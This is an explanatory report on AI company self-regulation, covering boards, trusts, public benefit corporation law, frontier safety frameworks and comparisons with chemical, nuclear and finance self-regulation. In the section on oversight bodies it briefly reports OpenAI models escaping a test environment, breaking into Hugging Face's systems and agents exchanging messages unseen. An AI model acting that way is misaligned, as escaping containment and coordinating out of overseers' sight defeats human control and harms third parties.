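# Whether AI companies can regulate themselves: boards, trusts, public benefit corporations and their track record

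## What it means for an AI company to regulate itself

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces the rules for its own conduct, without a public authority that can compel it. In artificial intelligence, the question mainly concerns frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. This report discusses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies have published policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual corporate structures, in which a trust or a nonprofit chooses some or all of the directors. These structures are meant to keep the companies following their safety rules even when doing so costs them money.

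Part of the case for self-regulation is that government regulation has weaknesses too. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), points out that regulators usually know less about a technology than the firms that make it, that an industry can gain influence over the agency meant to regulate it, and that AI research can move to another country. The paper also warns that an impressive corporate structure may lull governments into doing less than they should.

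### Control, rules and staff

Self-regulation has three layers, which are often conflated. The first is control of the company, which depends on who owns the voting shares, who sits on the board, and whether a trust or nonprofit has authority over them. The second is the safety rules that the company publishes. The third is what employees can do when they think the company is making a mistake. They can report it through an internal channel, refuse a task, resign or speak publicly, although a non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can prevent them from speaking publicly.

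The layers depend on each other, because a published rule has force only if someone with control of the company is willing to enforce it, and that person often relies on staff to learn of a breach. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how the link between staff and enforcement can weaken. Meta is developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. The reports go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer also approves model releases, so an employee who objects to a release would be complaining partly to the person who approved it.

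### How a corporation is governed

In an American corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors hire the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. They also set the chief executive's pay and can fire him or her. Directors have fiduciary duties, which means the law requires them to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders in every decision they make.

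Suppose a company has a model ready to sell and its safety testers ask for three more months. The shareholders, who elect the board, would lose money from the delay. People the model might harm have no vote unless they own stock. Directors tend to judge a chief executive by growth and share price, and they often pay the chief executive partly in stock. A chief executive who waits while a competitor releases a similar model will have to explain the lost sales to the board.

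Fiduciary duty rarely forces a board to release a model it thinks dangerous. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe a norm of shareholder wealth maximisation in US corporate law, strongest in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. This norm favours stockholders' returns when safety and profit conflict. But under the business judgment rule, courts seldom second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith, so a board could defend the three months as a way to protect the company's reputation. However, normally only stockholders can vote directors out or sue them for a breach of duty, and stockholders are unlikely to complain that a board was not cautious enough.

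Companies can alter any of these steps. A common change is to give founders shares with extra votes, as Google and Meta did when they went public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control shields a chief executive from impatient investors, which can help a founder who wants to be careful. But it gives the public no vote, and founders usually have a large stake in the profits themselves. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

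A company can also become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. Stockholders still elect a PBC's board unless the company arranges otherwise. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it added a trust because the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

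### Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. The best-known set in this field is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Such promises can lead to more detailed rules. Meta signed the commitments and presented its first safety policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, as in line with them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) records that the company replaced that policy in April 2026 with a longer one under a new name.

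Both Meta documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in a typical way. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Company staff test models for early signs of those capabilities. If a result crosses an alert threshold, which the company sets with some margin, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response. The response may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitoring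 of its users. Before the external release of a model that has reached a critical level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The company makes that final judgement itself, and the framework gives it wide discretion. For misuse risks, one listed consideration is whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, since one more such model would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but across an industry it lets the least careful company loosen the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind comes close to acknowledging this when it writes that its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also reserves the right to change the framework. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new governance section thin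 and found little accountability to anyone outside the company.

Some of these rules are no longer purely voluntary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and with European rules. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates that framework. The group considers it narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework, and it does omit the older document's promise to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical capability level. If the group's reading is right, OpenAI could break that promise, its most burdensome, without a fine under SB 53.

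### The five companies in December 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describe the two unusual arrangements. The rest of the table draws on Meta's framework, Google (2026), Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SpaceX filing is included because SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

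| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, publicly traded since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors. For the other three, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote | Management and the board. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints every director | The chief executive, or a committee of the Foundation's board |
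| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a conventional for-profit company | Alphabet's stockholders | An internal Launch Review forum |
| Meta | Conventional for-profit company | Meta's stockholders | The Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | SpaceX's stockholders. The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes at about 82% after the listing | Musk as chief executive, or a board whose election he controls |

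Only OpenAI has a body outside management, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with explicit written power over individual releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. Its power comes from a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, so a public authority was involved even in this piece of self-regulation.

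Anthropic's trust acts indirectly, by choosing most of the directors, who can instruct or replace the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a release. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the named decision-makers are inside the company, although Google also has a council on advanced AI that includes members of Alphabet's board.

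The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation that April, and gave up that status in May 2024. xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

### Four questions about an oversight body

Four questions make it possible to compare a trust, a nonprofit board and an internal review forum on the same terms:

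1. Does the body have the power to stop the company?
2. Does it have the information to know when it should?
3. Is it independent of the company's profits and managers?
4. Can those whom it oversees remove its members or rewrite its rules?

An oversight committee's power does not make up for a lack of information, because it cannot halt what it has not heard of. OpenAI's committee has real power and has used it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. Whether it gets the information it needs is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, which turned out to be the AI platform Hugging Face. Some staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate AI agents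 were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff.

Independence matters because a well-informed body with a veto may still not want to use it. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI allows Kolter on the commercial board only as a non-voting observer, and the OpenAI Foundation gave the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the same position in September 2026. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but its founders helped pick the first trustees.

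The last question is the easiest to overlook because it matters only when there is a conflict. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and it used that power in November 2023. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. Anthropic's trust has a vulnerability in its design. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

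A body that does poorly on one of these questions may still do some good. Kolter said that the committee's requests for more data had alone been enough to delay other models. Doing well on the fourth question also has a drawback, because, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe, a board that nobody can remove is hard to correct if it turns out to be incompetent, self-interested or wrong about its mission. Even a body that does well on all four still depends on its members' judgement. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

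### What counts as evidence

The evidence on self-regulation is all indirect, because no one can train the same models in the same market with and without an oversight body and compare the results. Economic theory and the history of other industries can show when self-regulation tends to last, but those lessons apply only if AI companies face similar conditions. Statutes and corporate charters establish who may do what, but they are incomplete. For example, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust is not public.

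Cases in which an oversight body tried to act test its power most directly, but they are few and the participants dispute what happened. Audits of company promises are broader and allow comparison between firms, but unless the auditor weights the promises, one that is easy to keep counts as much as one that is hard to keep. A company's conduct when a promise became hard to keep is therefore probably the best guide to whether its rules bind it, although outsiders often have to guess at the motive.

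People who resign have seen things that no auditor has, but they are a self-selected group, and some have signed contracts that limit what they can say. Lobbying records give some evidence of a company's intentions. A company that opposes a law requiring what it has already promised to do probably wants to keep the option of not doing it, though it may also have honest objections to how the law is drafted.

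## Theory and the record of other industries

The knowledge gap between AI companies and regulators is probably the best argument for letting the companies write their own rules. Much of what a regulator would need, such as details of training methods and safety tests, is secret or known to a company's staff but not written down. The law student Mark Thomas adds in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that government salaries and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret this information. Companies can also revise a rule in weeks, while a statute written for one generation of models may be out of date by the next.

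Companies also have selfish reasons to regulate themselves. The public tends to blame a whole industry for one firm's accident, so careful firms have a motive to restrain careless ones. Credible private rules may also persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, notes that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation in response to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on those grounds.

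The case against self-regulation starts with the fact that a company collects the revenue from releasing a dangerous model, while the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease may fall on people who never used its products. Victims can sue, but Thomas expects companies to discount any catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them. Competition also discourages companies from delaying releases. Companies can also withdraw their own promises, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a guarantee about new models, citing its competitors. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board when Altman returned, concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive.

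### The race in numbers

In this illustration, companies A and B have each finished a risky model. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to release it now or delay for more safety work. The table shows each company's earnings, in invented numbers, with A's first.

| | B delays | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A delays** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A releases** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

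If company B delays, company A earns 10 by delaying and 12 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 3 by delaying and 6 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both release and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had delayed. This can happen even if both companies fully understand the danger. Promising each other to delay doesn't help, because the promise doesn't change what each company earns from each choice.

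Now suppose a company that releases early faces an expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected penalty is above 3, delaying is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 4, for example, A earns 8 by releasing and 10 by delaying if B delays, and 2 by releasing and 3 by delaying if B releases. Both companies therefore delay, and neither pays a fine. If inspectors catch only half of early releases, the fine has to be above 6 to have this effect.

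With an expected penalty between 2 and 3, each company prefers to delay if it trusts the other to delay, and to release if it doesn't. An inspector who could assure each company that the other was waiting might then be enough to get both to delay.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly might also wait without needing a penalty, because one that releases early can expect its rival to stop waiting in future. With these numbers, that threat is enough if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. It fails if the companies cannot see each other's actions, or if they expect a single release to decide the market permanently.

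The example is favorable to self-regulation in one respect, because the companies themselves prefer that both delay. If each earned 11 when both released, neither would want a rule, however much everyone else lost.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried to restrain its members without penalties. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. A company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every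 year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) sets out two predictions about such schemes. Optimists expected executives to be embarrassed about falling behind their peers, members to develop shared norms, and engineers to swap techniques. Sceptics expected the worst polluters to join in order to hide among better companies, and members to adopt the codes on paper while skipping the expensive work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which a company enjoys the industry's improved reputation without helping to earn it.

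King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. In the main estimate, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but they found no sign that it had helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

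In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger objected that this study had not properly accounted for companies' choice to join. If companies with hard-to-clean plants joined to get help, their slow progress would reflect the plants rather than the programme. Their published paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), therefore relied on factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected pollution at a given plant. The result was worse for Responsible Care, with membership raising toxicity-weighted pollution across 3,278 plants by 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined.

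However, accidents seem to have become less common. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies' own rules should work better against failures that drive away customers than against harms to people who are not customers.

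The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This could mean that outsiders correctly judged the other companies to be safer, or that the programme was good public relations. King and Lenox had worried about the second possibility. Unlike a fishing community, which has to stop overfishing to protect its catch, an industry can protect its reputation by working on public perception.

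In 2002 the industry responded to the criticism. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and was introducing some third-party verification. From 2005 all members had to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that the outside audits many people want for AI companies may change little on their own.

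### The nuclear operators' institute

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded a strict self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every nuclear utility in the country belongs. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to evaluate each plant, and it keeps the reports confidential. According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO can take a plant's poor performance to the company's board, its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives, and its rating affects the plant's insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but it emerged from a review by senior executives with more authority.

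Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews and credited INPO with transforming an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. James Ellis, who ran INPO, presented figures showing that the typical plant's output rose from 63% of its potential to 92%. These figures measure reliability more than safety, and they suggest one reason INPO had a relatively easy job. A plant that avoids breakdowns sells more electricity, so some of the safety work probably paid for itself.

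It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was overseeing the same plants. A bad evaluation also did not always bring quick results. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records in its *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at that plant in December 1984. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator there dozing at the controls.

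Still, INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list the small number of companies, the regulation that limited competition between them, and the presence of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Utilities also shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on paying for nuclear accidents. Plants in effect insure each other, so every operator has a financial interest in the safety of the worst plant. The blogger Devanney calls this "a suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney, who has a low opinion of the NRC, gives it much less credit than King and Lenox do. On either view, a utility that ignored INPO risked more than embarrassment.

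Nuclear executives described INPO as a complement to government regulation when they testified in 2010 to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In 2011 the commission recommended a similar body for oil companies. It wanted the body to have sanctions as well as rewards, to be separate from the industry's lobby group, and to work alongside tougher federal oversight. The commission also said chemical manufacturers had improved through self-policing, which is hard to reconcile with the studies of pollution.

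### Supervised self-regulation in finance

American brokerage firms work under a hybrid system in which an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes the rules and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can overrule it. Thomas explains that a firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

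FINRA can act faster than a legislature. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

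The evidence that this works is thinner than the evidence on chemicals, because Thomas doesn't compare the supervised firms with similar firms outside the system. The SEC has repeatedly concluded that the benefits outweigh the risk of industry influence, but it runs the arrangement it is judging. There have also been serious failures. Bernie Madoff carried on an enormous fraud while he was among the brokers under supervision, and FINRA created a whistleblower office only afterwards. Finance does show that fierce competitors can operate under common rules when the law makes membership a condition of doing business.

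### How far the comparisons carry over

AI has an industry body of its own, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Thomas, every major frontier company except xAI belongs to it, and it helps them coordinate on managing risk. But membership is voluntary and no law backs its decisions.

| Body | What can happen to a bad member | Do members pay for each other's failures? | Competition among members |
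| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, after which it can keep operating | Through reputation | Strong |
| INPO | The NRC can close the plant, and insurance can cost more | Through liability and reputation | Limited |
| FINRA | FINRA can bar it from trading | Mostly through reputation | Strong |
| Frontier Model Forum | Expulsion at most, after which it can keep operating | Through reputation | Strong |

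INPO benefited because nuclear utilities shared liability and barely competed, while FINRA benefits because brokers, who compete hard, cannot leave the system. In both industries, a public authority could also stop a company from operating. No comparable authority backed the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, and the Frontier Model Forum is more like Responsible Care than like INPO or FINRA. SB 53 and the European rules don't give the Forum any power over its members.

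Frontier AI companies are few, which helps, because a dozen firms can watch each other more easily than 1,500 can. Otherwise the nuclear comparison is weak. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear that a rival would take its customers. A scandal at one AI company might bring stricter laws for all of them, but it might also send that company's customers to its rivals. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. INPO's inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look for trouble. The policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI researchers do not fully understand how their systems work or how to control them. Inspectors of AI companies would therefore have less established practice to enforce.

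Finance is closer to AI in how firms compete, but much of FINRA's work is punishing past misconduct, and a broker can often repay a cheated client. A fine could not undo an engineered pandemic, so a self-regulatory body for AI would have to block some releases in advance, often on disputed evidence.

The effects of self-regulation are also hard to measure. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record that reports dangerous capabilities or near misses in the same way for every company, so a failing programme could go unnoticed for years.

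### Two proposals

Thomas wants Congress to give AI something like FINRA. A new federal agency would supervise the Frontier Model Forum, and companies above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or research spending, would have to join. The Forum would write safety rules subject to the agency's approval. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit results from further tests before release. A developer that skipped them could be fined or have its model suspended, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing. This would add the penalty that the race lacks, and it would protect the companies from antitrust suits when they agreed on common standards.

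The main objection is that the companies would dominate the body meant to control them, because it would have only about a dozen members, all rich and influential, and each would have a seat on the board. Thomas replies that any regulator faces this risk, that independent directors and whistleblower protections would reduce it, and that a dozen companies are easier to supervise than 3,000 brokers. However, FINRA can expel one broker without disturbing the market, whereas suspending a leading AI company's main product would disrupt many businesses, and the company would know this. Thomas also claims that every company would face the same standard, but that standard would not bind companies beyond the reach of American law, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Mark, he acknowledged that many details of the plan were still open.

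Ball prefers several competing private regulators to a single body, partly because a central regulator would tend to add rules and costs over time. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to set standards and audit AI companies once a year. Companies that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during internal work and attacked someone else's systems.

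The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a private regulator it found negligent, and every company under that regulator would then lose its legal protection. This would give each member a reason to care about the others' conduct, as shared liability did for nuclear utilities. Thomas objects that Ball also wants small regulators for niche products, whose few members would put little pressure on one another.

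The incentive to join may also be weakest for the most serious risks. Protection from lawsuits is valuable to a company that expects to pay damages for ordinary misuse, but much less so in a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company whether or not it had joined. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, which the commission would save for serious misconduct, and by then the harm might already have happened.

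## What public benefit corporation law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their promises already have a legal basis in the same statute. Delaware introduced the form on 1 August 2013, and Plerhoples (2014), in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out*, counted 55 companies that chose it in the first three months. The rules take up eight short sections of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*, §§ 361–368). Under them, directors have considerable freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone has the power to make them do so.

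### What directors must weigh

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the document that creates the corporation. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, scientific or technological, among other things. Anthropic's prospectus gives the company's benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 charter instead named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement." Neither version specifies what would count as irresponsible.

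Section 365 requires directors to balance the company's stated public benefit, stockholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects, but it does not rank the three or set a minimum weight for any of them.

The law requires directors to consider safety but leaves the decision to them. Suppose again that a board's safety testers want three more months with a finished model. Under section 365, directors meet their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." If they read the test results, discuss the lost sales and agree to wait, a stockholder who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose. The same provision would protect them if they read the results and released the model the next morning, unless the results were so alarming that no sensible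 person would have gone ahead.

The requirement to have no conflict of interest is also weaker than it sounds, because owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict in a decision about the balance unless it would also create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with a billion dollars of stock can therefore count as disinterested when voting on whether to delay a product that would raise the share price.

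Directors who get the balance wrong face little personal liability. Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under Section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise.

Under the statute, directors expressly owe no duty to people just because they would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Directors must weigh the interests of a hospital that an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down, for example, but they owe the hospital no duty. OpenAI's directors must set profit aside on safety questions, but that stricter duty comes from commitments to state attorneys general, not from this statute.

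### The report every two years

At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under Section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore sets the goals and standards and judges its own company against them. An AI company could choose the number of safety papers it publishes as its objective and report success, much as chemical companies could under Responsible Care.

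A charter may also require the company to publish its statements, issue them more often or obtain outside certification, but Delaware law requires none of these. Many other states require outside evaluations and public yearly reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), a law firm's note to clients.

In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Christopher Marquis (2025), a management professor at Cambridge, objects that a company can neglect its obligations without the public ever knowing, and that the benefits AI companies name are too vague for anyone to judge. Listing a company's shares reduces the secrecy but not the vagueness. Anyone can then buy a share, and a document sent to so many stockholders will not stay private for long.

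Companies often fail to write a public report even where the law requires one. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) examined early benefit corporations, as most states call the form, and found that fewer than 10% had complied. Most states had set no specific penalty for failing to report. Early adopters are a poor guide to Anthropic, whose legal department is unlikely to miss a filing, but the finding suggests that a reporting duty without a penalty achieves little. In Delaware, outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate for private companies because the statements need not be public.

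### Who can sue

Under section 367, stockholders who think the board has got the balance wrong can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need at least 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

For Anthropic the difference is very large. Its last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Two percent of that is $19.3 billion, though this figure is approximate because the law counts outstanding shares, while such valuations often include stock the company has promised but not yet issued.

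In November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each for its Nasdaq listing. At that price, the $2 million holding required to sue is about 24,100 shares. A hundred employees with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000, could sue together. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes the required holding about 1/750,000 of the company. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so even a co-founder with 240 million would probably have failed the old test alone.

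Stockholders still face other obstacles despite the lower threshold. A suit over how the board balanced competing interests would normally be a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the corporation's behalf. The plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the decision, so an activist cannot buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and then sue over it. Any damages go to the corporation, while the plaintiffs risk paying for a case they will probably lose, because section 365 defers heavily to the board.

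Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, argued in 2024 that AI companies can make a credible commitment to a social mission only by giving outsiders both the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so. Anthropic's listing gave many more people that power but did not strengthen the incentive to use it. Those most likely to use it are probably investors who care about safety for its own sake, such as a charitable foundation or worried employees.

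Investors who think the company is too careful can use the same rule. The stockholders' financial interests are part of the balance, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could sue, claiming that the board had given them too little weight. It would face the same deference to the board and would probably lose too. While a company's shares are unlisted, as OpenAI's are, the 2% rule protects its directors from both kinds of plaintiff. The OpenAI Foundation holds enough stock to pass the test easily, but it doesn't need to sue the directors because it can replace them.

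People harmed by AI cannot sue under section 367 unless they own enough stock. They may be able to claim damages under other laws, such as those on negligence or defective products, but the company's PBC status gives them no additional claim. State attorneys general have no role in the statute either. They can enforce a nonprofit's mission, although Tallarita considers them too busy and understaffed to do it well.

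### Dropping the status

A PBC can convert back to an ordinary corporation by amending its charter. Until 2020, this required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Delaware amended its law that year to require only a simple majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Section 363, which used to set the higher threshold, now contains only a rule about mergers with nonprofits. In 2019, holders of 40% of the shares could have stopped the other 60% from abandoning the public benefit, but today they cannot.

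The change mainly helped companies that wanted to become public benefit corporations, but it also made it easier to give up that status. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* notes that the amendment also abolished appraisal rights in these conversions, which had let objecting stockholders make the company buy their shares at a fair price.

The board must still propose a charter amendment dropping public benefit status before stockholders can vote on it, and a company can set a higher voting threshold in its charter. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which would be enough to drop the status unless the charter requires more. But the founders would first need the agreement of the board, and the trust elects a majority of its members.

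Most listed PBCs have not used the second protection, a supermajority vote to end the status or change the public benefit. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had listed by the end of 2023, excluding those that went public by merging with a shell company. Only four required such a vote. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers were familiar with such provisions. Nine of the 19 had more than one class of shares, which can protect a mission by keeping the founders in control, as long as they still believe in it.

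### How listed companies have behaved

There is little evidence that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what a company does. Dammann matched each of the 19 PBCs with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been public for as long. The PBCs' environmental, social and governance ratings were not significantly different. With only 19 PBCs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement, and such ratings are a crude measure of whether a company keeps its promises. However, 16 of the 19 were certified, or had a subsidiary certified, by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social performance. Delaware did not require this, so these companies evidently wanted some outside scrutiny.

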